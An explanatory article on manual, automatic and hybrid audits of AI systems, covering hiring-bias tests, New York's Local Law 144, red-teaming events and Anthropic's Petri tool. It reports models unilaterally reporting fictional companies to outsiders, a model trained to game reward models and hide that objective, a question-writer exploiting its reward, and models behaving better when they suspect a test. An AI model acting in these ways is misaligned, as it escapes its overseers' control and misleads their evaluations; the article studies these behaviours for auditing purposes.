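# Manual, automatic and hybrid audits of AI systems: what each finds, misses and costs

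## What does it mean to audit an AI system by hand, by machine or by both?

An AI audit is a systematic test of how an AI system behaves and where it fails. The system being tested, called the target, is now usually a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) or a product built on one. Auditors look for problems such as dangerous advice, invented facts, leaks of private data and unequal treatment of different groups. A developer may audit a model before releasing it, a regulator may demand an audit to check that a product complies with the law, and academics and journalists audit systems that other people own.

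The word "audit" comes from financial accounting, but much of the method comes from social science, where an audit study is a field experiment, often on discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used such studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names that sounded either White or Black. The White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks (reviewed in Mökander, 2023, *Auditing of AI*).

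Miranda Bogen, in the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, observes that "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (playing an adversary who tries to provoke failures) are sometimes synonyms and sometimes mean very different activities. Bogen places these activities on a scale from exploring a system with no fixed list of harms to checking one precise number. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, is at the precise end. Bogen thinks it works well for comparing companies but badly for discovering new forms of discrimination. Mökander distinguishes audits of a system's outputs from audits of how its maker manages quality. The choice between hand and machine matters mostly for audits of outputs, because these consist of tests that a person or a program could write, run and mark.

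### The stages of an audit

A company might use a language model to screen job applications. The model takes a job posting and an application, and outputs whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. To test whether the model treats Black and White applicants unequally, an auditor builds pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

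The auditor first decides which system to test, which groups to compare and what would count as a failure. The auditor then hypothesizes where unequal treatment might appear, perhaps only in sales jobs or only when an applicant has been out of work. Next, the auditor writes the tests (the résumés, the names and the question to the assistant), runs them and scores each response. One response is weak evidence, so the auditor combines the scores into a figure for the whole set and reports it to somebody who can act on it.

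*AI auditing* (2024) instead divides an audit into four stages: discovering harms, identifying standards, analysing performance, and communicating the results. Giving standards their own stage is useful because the standard can determine the verdict. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the assistant calls back 56% of White applicants and 54% of Black applicants, the ratio is about 0.96, so the assistant passes even if the auditor has run enough pairs to be sure that the gap is not due to chance.

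How many pairs are enough? Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each of fourteen models. Most pairs carry no information about the gap, since both applicants get the same answer. The informative ones are the b pairs in which only the White-named applicant gets a yes and the c pairs in which only the Black-named applicant does. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, compares them:

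χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points and a χ² of about 186. If an auditor tested the same model by hand with 100 pairs, about six pairs would split at the same rates, four one way and two the other. The χ² would be below 0.2, and the auditor would have no grounds for calling the model biased.

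### Who does each stage

Manual, automatic and hybrid audits differ in who does the work. In a manual audit, people devise the tests, read the responses and judge them. In an automatic audit, AI models do these tasks, following instructions that a person wrote. An auditor model devises the tests and converses with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript, the full record of the test, against a written rubric. In a hybrid audit, people and models share the work, and people typically set the scope and confirm the findings.

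These labels apply to whole audits, but auditors have to decide how to divide the work between people and machines at each stage. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) took this stage-by-stage approach in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* when they designed HAAC, a system for shared auditing. They call a stage automated if a model does it without a person reviewing each output, augmented if a model proposes and a person decides, and reserved if a person does it unaided. The hybrid column below shows one possible allocation for the hiring assistant.

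| Stage | Manual | Automatic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Person chooses groups and standard | Person, in a written instruction | Person (reserved) |
| Form hypotheses | Person | Person starts, auditor model elaborates | Model suggests jobs and settings, person picks (augmented) |
| Write tests | Person writes résumés and assigns names | Auditor model | Model drafts, person checks that only the name differs (augmented) |
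| Run tests | Person submits each application | Auditor model | Software (automated) |
| Score responses | Person reads every answer | Judge model | Judge model flags, person confirms (augmented) |
| Combine scores | Person | Software | Software (automated) |
| Report | Person | Software lists scores and worst cases | Model drafts, person edits and signs (augmented) |

Automatic audits still involve a good deal of human work. In Anthropic's published comparison of manual evaluation with its automatic auditing tool, Petri, both processes begin with formulating a hypothesis and designing scenarios. According to the tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the user also chooses the scoring dimensions, the models that act as auditor and judge, and the maximum length of a conversation, or accepts defaults that somebody else chose. In the hiring audit, if the person who writes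 the seed instruction (the short text that tells the auditor model what to investigate) mentions race but forgets age, the auditor model may write ten thousand tests that hardly cover the treatment of older applicants.

### Scripts, the older automation

Auditors automated parts of their work long before language models could help. Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing platforms such as Google and YouTube. Auditors could read a platform's code, question its users, send it repeated queries by program (a scraping audit), let programs pose as users (a sock puppet audit), or recruit a crowd of people as testers. In scraping and sock puppet audits, a person decides in advance what the program will send and record. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that a few hired assistants could run enough tests, especially when nobody knew which kind of discrimination to look for and several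 variables had to change at once. They still preferred recruiting a crowd to using scripts, largely for legal reasons. Researchers whose programs posed as users appeared to be at risk under US computer-misuse law, while researchers who paid people to do the same thing did not, a difference Sandvig and colleagues thought absurd.

Gao and colleagues ran a modern scripted audit. Their fixed prompt told the target to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word. A program then searched the answer for the first "yes" or "no" and threw out anything else, so no judge model had to interpret the replies. The method is easy to repeat across models, and doing so showed that the bias changed direction over time. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, while each of the thirteen models from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

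A script like this cannot interpret wording, though. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) covers nearly a million résumé summaries that language models wrote under systematically varied names, and it traces the name-linked differences mainly to evaluative wording rather than to the facts the models took from the résumé. A search for "yes" would miss those differences. Word lists help a little. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used dictionaries to measure warmth and agency in the recommendations that five models wrote for matched applicants. Recommendations for the female versions contained more warmth words and fewer agency words. But the researchers had put gender-coded descriptions into the applications, and the difference shrank sharply once they removed those words from the count. A word count alone cannot show whether a model is repeating an applicant's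 own phrases or evaluating the applicant.

Language models changed how tests are written and graded. Given a few sentences of instruction, an auditor model can invent a job posting, an applicant and a hiring manager, talk with the target over many turns, and adapt to its replies. A judge model can read a recommendation and score whether it treats one applicant more coldly than another. The person writing the instructions only has to describe what to look for, rather than script every test and foresee every form an answer might take. However, the results now also depend on the auditor and judge models, both of which can make mistakes.

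### Measuring the audit itself

A large audit can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem familiar to social scientists, because evaluators want to measure things, such as fairness, that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently. They separate four levels. For the hiring assistant, the background concept is everything that people might mean by unfair hiring. The auditor narrows this to an explicit definition, called the systematized concept, which here is a difference in callback rates between applications that differ only in the name. The instruments are the list of names, the prompt and the program that looks for "yes". The measurement is the resulting number, such as 2.12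 points. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instruments, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

The hiring audit can go wrong at several points in turning a concept into a number. Keita and colleagues point out that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race. A gap between names may therefore partly reflect class. The results also depend on the setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple tests in which models showed little bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

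An audit's result can also depend on which output it measures. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries, each in two recruiter roles, and the male version of an application got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Gao and colleagues had counted callbacks and found that ten of the twelve newer models they tested for gender bias favoured women. The two teams tested different sets of models, and the gendered descriptions explain a good part of the salary gap. Even so, an employer who checked only callbacks would not know how the same assistant affects pay.

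(Correction: the last sentence above has a stray fragment in it. It should read: "Even so, an employer who checked only callbacks would have no idea what the same assistant does to pay.")

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use a borrowed formula to distinguish reliability ("can it be repeated?") from validity ("is it right?"). If the assistant accepts an application on Monday and rejects the identical one on Tuesday, a difference in how it treats two names may be noise. The order of a list can also produce a misleading difference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five current models rank candidates four at a time. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured in the rankings. An auditor who always listed the White names first could mistake an effect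 of position for an effect of race.

The remaining terms describe how well an audit finds failures. Suppose the assistant treats names unequally in 20 of 200 kinds of job, and the audit flags 25 kinds, 15 of them correctly. Recall, the share of real failures that the audit flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the audit wrongly flags, is 10 out of 180, or about 6%. Coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations and failure types the audit tests. An audit that tests only office jobs covers little of the labour market, however many pairs it contains.

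Recall is the hardest of these to establish because nobody knows how many failures a real system has. Auditors can address this by planting failures themselves. Vohra and Ravikiran inserted artificial disparities into rankings of emergency patients, another task in their study. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but their estimate of 0.08 for a planted disparity of 0.10 had a margin of error that included zero. They also checked for false positives with placebo comparisons between sets of names from the same demographic group, where any gap was a false alarm.

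An auditor wants to run many tests, judge each one well, and be confident that the tests mean something, but effort spent on one of these goals tends to leave less for the others. Gao and colleagues could run tens of thousands of pairs because they reduced each answer to one word, which needed no interpretation. A recruiter who read full recommendations would notice more, but might get through only a hundred pairs, too few to detect a two-point gap. A judge model can read in bulk, but the auditor then has to check its judgements.

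Repeating a test does not help if the test measures nothing. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one résumé under four names, each signalling a different race, and the models ranked all four candidates equal every time, as the instructions allowed. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models almost always picked out a fairness test. The cleanest comparison in the study therefore could not give an estimate of racial preference, however many times it was run.

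## What do human auditors find, and what limits them?

One résumé under four names is an obvious test, and the models identified it as one. People using a product for its ordinary purpose give a model no such clue, and they have found many well-known failures of AI systems. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collected fifteen cases in which users noticed a harmful behaviour in daily use and then investigated it, often knowing little about how the algorithm worked.

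### Ordinary users

One of these cases began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's software cropped large images to the part it predicted people would look at, and the preview showed only the lighter-skinned man who had posted it. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, so a user swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared.

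That was a respectable experiment because each test changed one thing and kept the rest fixed. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but missed the problem. Shen and colleagues attribute this to people using the cropping tool in ways its team had not anticipated. They also describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

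Users investigate what catches their attention, though. In 2019 another Twitter user had pointed out that the same software cropped the heads off two women in a news picture and kept the heads of two men. Hardly anybody joined in, and nothing changed. Publicity doesn't track the strength of the evidence either. Small businesses suspected for years that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. They got a great deal of press and filed many lawsuits, but never proved it. Guests on Booking.com showed that a hotel given the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10. Few people heard about it, although the company later lowered the minimum to 1. The guests probably had the easier job because they chose the inputs and saw the output, whereas the business owners had to guess why a review had disappeared.

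In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such discoveries less accidental by building a website where people can compare the images that two prompts produce, look at worked examples and file a structured report. In a three-week study, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and could then discuss the findings in a forum. They filed 164 reports, about three quarters of which compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to the images for "Indian people", which were clearly of better quality. The student reported this as unfair to "people like me who come from Pakistan". A student with no tie to either country might never have tried that pair.

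### Crowds and specialists

A much larger public exercise was held in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They held over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in two and a half days, according to the organizers' report, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. In ITPro Today's summary, the main result was that contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their rules and very easy to make them state falsehoods.

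The number of failures found in each category probably reflects the contest's scoring as well as the models. KQED described a game board that offered 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 points for bias against a group of people. Contestants presumably focused on the failures they thought would earn the most points.

Specialists catch errors that testers without their expertise could miss. Park and colleagues mention mushroom-foraging books on Amazon, suspected of being AI-generated, that recommended identifying species by smell or taste, which mycologists consider life-threatening. A tester who knew nothing about mushrooms could easily have marked the advice as helpful.

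Large developers also employ permanent teams of experts. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2024) presents eight lessons from the work of Microsoft's team, including that the human element of red teaming is crucial and that harms such as bias are pervasive but difficult to measure. These lessons are experienced people's judgements about their own profession, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment in which someone other than the auditors knows the right answer.

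### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a game with four teams of human researchers.

The flaw concerned reward models. Developers train a chatbot partly by having a second AI, the reward model, score its answers in imitation of human judgement, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even in an omelette. They trained a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents stating that reward models make these mistakes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the model's belief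 that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit having this objective.

The organizers did not tell the four teams how the model had been made, and gave them different levels of access to it. One team could not see the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to name the reward models' mistakes as the cause and identify the 52 behaviours.

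Three teams succeeded. The team without the training data failed.

The teams began with fairly simple methods. They chatted with the model and listed its oddities. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, and its continuation sometimes showed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Some teams also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components called features. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

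These methods led the teams to the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. The remaining work was easy, because they could read the list or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject. On the best team, one researcher found this data in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searching the features that became active.

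The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well, so the result was less impressive than it first seemed. The features were more useful in a harder case, where the auditor starts from the chocolate omelette. A text search then returns only other recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model mistakes. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

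These audits show that skilled people can find a hidden objective, at least when the training data contain a written explanation of it. Anthropic warns that real flaws may not come with one. Only four teams tried and three succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of such teams runs from about 19% to 99%. Access to the data seems to have been decisive, and the way the successful teams found the objective supports that. But if exactly one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

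The game is expensive to repeat with people. The original players already know the answer, so each new trial needs new researchers or a new flaw. An AI agent can start each trial with no memory of earlier ones, which is one reason researchers later had agents play the same game.

### What limits a human audit

Park and colleagues name three limits on human auditing: the scale of the task, the shortage of expertise and the psychological harm to auditors. Scale is the easiest to quantify. A hundred kinds of job, fifty names, twenty company descriptions and ten career histories make a million different applications for the hiring assistant. At one pair a minute, a person would need about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to work through Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs for a single model. All fourteen of their models would take nearly three years, and most would be obsolete by then.

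Finding failures by hand also involves many dead ends. The WeAudit students explored about five sets of prompts for every report they filed. Several students who filed few reports relative to their effort wrote some of the reports that industry practitioners valued most, so paying by the report would underpay them.

Few human auditors have much experience. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who worked in or close to red teaming of generative AI, more than half of whom had been doing it for under a year. The sample is small, and recruiting through social media and personal contacts may have favoured newcomers. Still, the field is too new for many people to have worked in it for long.

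Adding more auditors does not necessarily widen the range of harms they find. Of the 205 tags that the WeAudit students used to mark affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. No report combined, for example, education with disability. The students tended to look for the kinds of harm they had already heard of. Students who viewed more worked examples filed more reports per prompt tried (a correlation of 0.77), but those who viewed many often submitted close variations on them. Showing people which topics others had neglected pushed some of them into new areas, as 12 of the 45 said, but the gap between popular and neglected topics remained wide.

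The DEF CON organizers seem to have reached a similar view of improvised testing. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the following year's event as less flashy and more procedural. The organizers moved away from hunting for one-off prompts and tried to simulate a realistic evaluation.

People also disagree about what they have found. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers to check the students' reports, and on average about 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful. This is a weak test of agreement, since people can understand a complaint without sharing it. When agreement was low, it was usually because the report was unclear. In a few cases, though, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came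 from students in marginalized groups that had few members among the checkers.

Majority voting would make this worse. Suppose only people from a certain group can recognize an insult, they make up 10% of the checkers, and five randomly chosen checkers vote on each report. The chance that at least three belong to the group is less than 1%, so the vote would reject nearly every valid report. Adding checkers from the same pool would make the error more certain. An auditor who averages away all disagreement as noise may therefore lose the findings that ordinary users were brought in to provide. The WeAudit forum was more useful here because people gave reasons. For example, one student argued that the pictures of angry men and angry women were quite similar, which a developer can check.

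The work also strains auditors, who read harmful material and sometimes have to invent it to test a system properly. Deng and colleagues ran their first study with university students, partly to avoid burdening marginalized communities. As a result, they did not recruit specifically from the communities most likely to recognize the harms. This trade-off seems hard to avoid, because the people best able to recognize a harm are often those it affects.

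### Vague standards in New York

All of these limits apply even when auditors have a clear task and a cooperative client. Auditors working under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, often had neither. The law requires employers to publish impact ratios by sex and by race, a simple calculation that compares selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule, but it does not set a minimum ratio.

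To calculate selection rates by sex or ethnicity, an auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report on interviews with auditors and other experts, found that many employers had no record of applicants' sex or ethnicity. Some employers argued that they therefore could not be biased. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, which the law prohibits. One interviewee recalled a client that assumed a 50/50 split between men and women for all its selection rates. If an auditor assumes an even split among both the applicants and the people selected, the impact ratio is 1.0 whatever the tool did.

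The law also left employers to decide whether it applied to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and an employer could argue that its tool was exempt because a person always clicks the final button. Groves counted about 20 published audits by March 2024, in a city with about 200,000 employers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 by November 2024 after hundreds of hours of searching, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may have decided that its tool was out of scope.

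The published audits mostly look reassuring. An earlier study cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in 13 reports were above the four-fifths line of 0.8. But Gerchick and colleagues show that counting applicants with no recorded sex or race could often reverse the verdict. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, and none of another 30 applicants who did not state their sex advance. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate falls to 45/130, or about 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.69, but the auditor cannot tell which ratio is right. Gerchick and colleagues also criticize audits that combined data in opaque ways or relied on "test data" instead of an employer's own hiring records.

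Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while reviewers at the city's own agency had checked the same companies against the same law and found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

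Some of this was fixable, and Groves's interviewees credited the law with giving auditors a standard test and prompting some companies to take more care with AI. But a correct calculation is of little use if the auditor cannot get the data. An AI auditor would have worked faster, but it would have calculated the same ratios from the same incomplete spreadsheet.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers, the major companies building the most capable models, to commission yearly independent audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Groves found that the technology industry had no formal standards of practice for such audits, so the audit method will depend heavily on who writes them before 2028. The law is firmer about access. Developers must give the auditor everything reasonably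 necessary, including unredacted versions of documents they publish, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, rather than testing what its models say.

### Ability and responsibility

The list of things machines do badly, which people often cite in defense of human auditing, is getting shorter. *GPT-Red* (2026) shows that by July 2026 an automated attacker had substantially outperformed human red-teamers at finding attacks that worked. People are probably still better at noticing harms that nobody thought to look for, and at judging whether an answer is harmful given who asked and why. Park and colleagues consider models unreliable at that judgment. But the evidence that users see what experts miss, including WeAudit and the Twitter case, comes from studies with no AI auditor for comparison, so it doesn't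 show whether users also see what a current model would miss.

A model can list harms, perhaps better than a city council could, but deciding which harms count and answering for the verdict seem to be a different sort of task. Local Law 144 requires tests for race and sex but not for age or disability, although discrimination on those grounds was already a familiar concern. The people who wrote the rules had the authority to include age but chose not to. Researchers cited by Gerchick and colleagues attribute the gap partly to industry lobbying.

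Face recognition is a similar case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial systems, but Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that it did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. It had the technical skill to do so earlier, but nobody had assigned it that task. It took an outside audit, Gender Shades, to put the subject on the agenda. The institute had been overlooking that systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

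The Pakistani student was able to notice a harm that the other students missed, and a model might acquire that ability. If a model could perfectly predict which pictures Pakistanis would find insulting, a company could use it to find problems much faster. Somebody would still have to decide how much the insult matters compared with, say, the cost of retraining the image generator. The people insulted have a claim to be heard in that decision, whether or not they are good at predicting what will insult people.

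Taking responsibility for an audit's verdict depends even less on skill. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audits in nine industries and lists four things an auditor needs: independence, resources, competence and access. A model could have the last three. Independence means having no conflict of interest, for instance because the audited company neither chooses nor pays the auditor, and an auditor can't gain it through skill. The paper also treats judging the evidence as a separate responsibility from collecting it. At nuclear power plants, for example, company staff help collect evidence about cybersecurity, but public bodies judge it, even though the staff presumably know the plants better.

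The law could let a model issue verdicts and make its owner liable for mistakes. The owner would then be answering for the verdict, because a model cannot pay damages or lose a licence.

Using a human auditor does not guarantee accountability to the people affected, either. One of Groves's interviewees, at a firm that prepares employers for audits, cared about job candidates but did not think the firm had to satisfy their needs as well as the client's. Raji and colleagues add that a company can distort even a hired consultant's work if it controls publication. A person who signs a report also needs enough ability, time and access to check it. An auditor who accepted an assumed 50/50 split could sign the result but could not vouch for it. Someone who approved ten thousand machine-written transcripts after reading only fifty could not vouch for them either.

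## How does an audit run by AI models work?

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to test another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters from the AI company DeepMind. Gopher also wrote all the test questions. The researchers gave it the opening of a list ("List of questions to ask someone: 1.") and let it continue until they had half a million different questions. A smaller model, trained to recognize offensive language, then checked the chatbot's replies and flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

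The researchers also trained Gopher to ask more provocative questions. If r is the probability, in the smaller model's estimate, that a reply is offensive, the question that drew the reply earned a reward of

−log(1 − r)

which is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and about 4.6 when r is 0.99. A second term in the training penalized the question-writer for drifting too far from its earlier habits. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Gopher had found that the chatbot gave offensive answers to questions like "If you were invisible, what would you do?", and it kept asking them. An auditor who only counted failures would have thought this the best method of all. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as provocative as those of paid human testers.

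However, 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the half million that Gopher wrote before the extra training. People more often provoked the chatbot by being rude, while Gopher often got an offensive reply to a polite question. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different failures, and offered their method as a complement to manual testing.

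Since then, auditor models have moved from asking single questions to holding long conversations, in which they also simulate the software around the target. Judge models that follow written rubrics have largely replaced classifiers trained to detect one kind of failure.

### Petri, step by step

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, works in this newer way. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the procedure, which in outline is:

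```
for each seed instruction that a person has chosen:
    the auditor model plans a scenario
    it writes the target's system message, tools and first user message
    repeat:
        the target replies or calls a tool
        the auditor reads this, then does one of the following:
            writes the next user message or an invented tool result
            goes back to an earlier point and tries something else
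            ends the conversation
    until the auditor has ended it or 30 turns have passed
    the judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each dimension
a person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores
```

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model flatters its users and writes this seed: "Play a best man who has written a forty-minute wedding speech and is proud of it. See whether the target tells him it is too long."

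The auditor model fills in the rest, and might add that the wedding is on Saturday and the best man is called Tom. It writes a system message (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot) telling the target to act as a writing assistant, and gives the target a tool for opening documents. Then it writes Tom's first message, which asks for an opinion on the attached speech. The target sees only these things, not the seed or the auditor's plan.

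When the target calls the tool to open the speech, the auditor model makes up a speech and returns it as the contents of the file. No real code runs, so a person can set up an audit in an imaginary bank or hospital about as easily as one about a wedding. The drawback is that everything the target sees is only as convincing as the auditor model can make it.

Suppose the target calls the speech warm but advises Tom to cut it to seven minutes. The auditor can now go back to the start, which Petri's developers call a rollback. The target keeps no record of the exchange, but the auditor does and can try a different approach. This time Tom mentions that he worked on the speech for three months and that his wife's yawning hurt his feelings. The target calls the speech heartfelt and suggests trimming one anecdote. Together, the two conversations show that the target can recognize that the speech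 is too long but may not say so if the user seems fragile.

The judge model then reads the transcript, in which the messages are numbered and the branches marked, and scores each dimension with a written justification. It might give 6 out of 10 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cite the message with the word "heartfelt". It also scores the audit itself. If the auditor model had invented a speech of only two short paragraphs, the target would have been right not to complain about the length. In that case, a high score for "auditor failure" should warn the reader. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to check these scores first and to drop or repeat any audit that went wrong.

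Rollback also makes the judge's task harder. In the documentation's example, a user at the start of a manic episode wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The sample judgment gives the target a 6 for sycophancy because it then helped "despite flags in the original user message". But if the auditor had replaced that message, the target could no longer see it, and helping to plan a road trip is usually fine. A person reading this transcript would therefore need to check which messages the target could see in each branch.

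### The first results

For the first release, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds covering deception, sycophancy, resistance to shutdown and other behaviours. Each model got an overall score for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with about 0.15, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's older GPT-4o, scored about 0.42 to 0.44.

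Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, came first in the company's own test, which is a little awkward. Anthropic noted that the model tended to speculate about whether it was being tested. This complicates the comparison, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic called the whole evaluation "very provisional".

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported "worryingly high rates" of deception towards users in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2. The highest average score for deception was about 0.07. That average could come from a few serious lies or many slight evasions, so it does not mean that the model lied in 7% of conversations. It also depends on how many of the seeds gave the model any reason to lie. These three models did score worse than the others, but their scores are weak evidence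 of how often users encounter a lie.

The individual transcripts were perhaps more informative than the averages. In some of them the target worked as an agent inside a fictional company, came across evidence of wrongdoing among the files for a routine task, and tried to report it to outsiders without asking anyone. Anthropic considers this inappropriate for current models, because they often see only part of the picture and could leak private information by mistake. Some targets tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following a familiar story in which an employee who finds a secret memo is supposed to expose it. A person writing all the tests by hand might not have thought to include harmless acts, but Petri made them easy to test once the behaviour had appeared.

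Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the transfer would help people see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The transfer removes one conflict of interest, but a laboratory that runs Petri on its own models still chooses the settings and decides what to publish.

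The library of seeds has grown faster than the list of dimensions the judge scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds to the original 111, on subjects such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. The current documentation gives the total as "over 170". The judge had 36 default dimensions at the first release, according to HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier*, and now has 38. Running the full set of seeds typically takes a few hours.

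### Investigators, evaluation builders and breadth-first testers

Petri suits an auditor who wants to know whether anything about a model looks worrying. Other questions need a different kind of agent, and in 2025 Anthropic described three agents it had built to help with its own audits.

An investigator agent tries to find out what is wrong with a particular model. Anthropic's investigator could chat with the target, search its training data and examine its internal features, much like the human teams in the game with the hidden objective. In one run, it found features that suggested the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The agent's main weakness was sticking to its first ideas. Anthropic therefore ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which more than tripled the success rate.

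In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a later, more structured investigator agent. It logs its observations and keeps a separate list of behaviours that the target might be hiding. When its turns run out, it must cut the list to at most ten candidates. Listing several possibilities probably makes the agent less likely to focus too narrowly on one. The agent can also use Petri as a tool, running a broad audit first and then following up on the results. In the experiments, a run succeeded if any of the ten candidates was right, so an auditor using such an agent on a real model might still have nine false leads to rule out.

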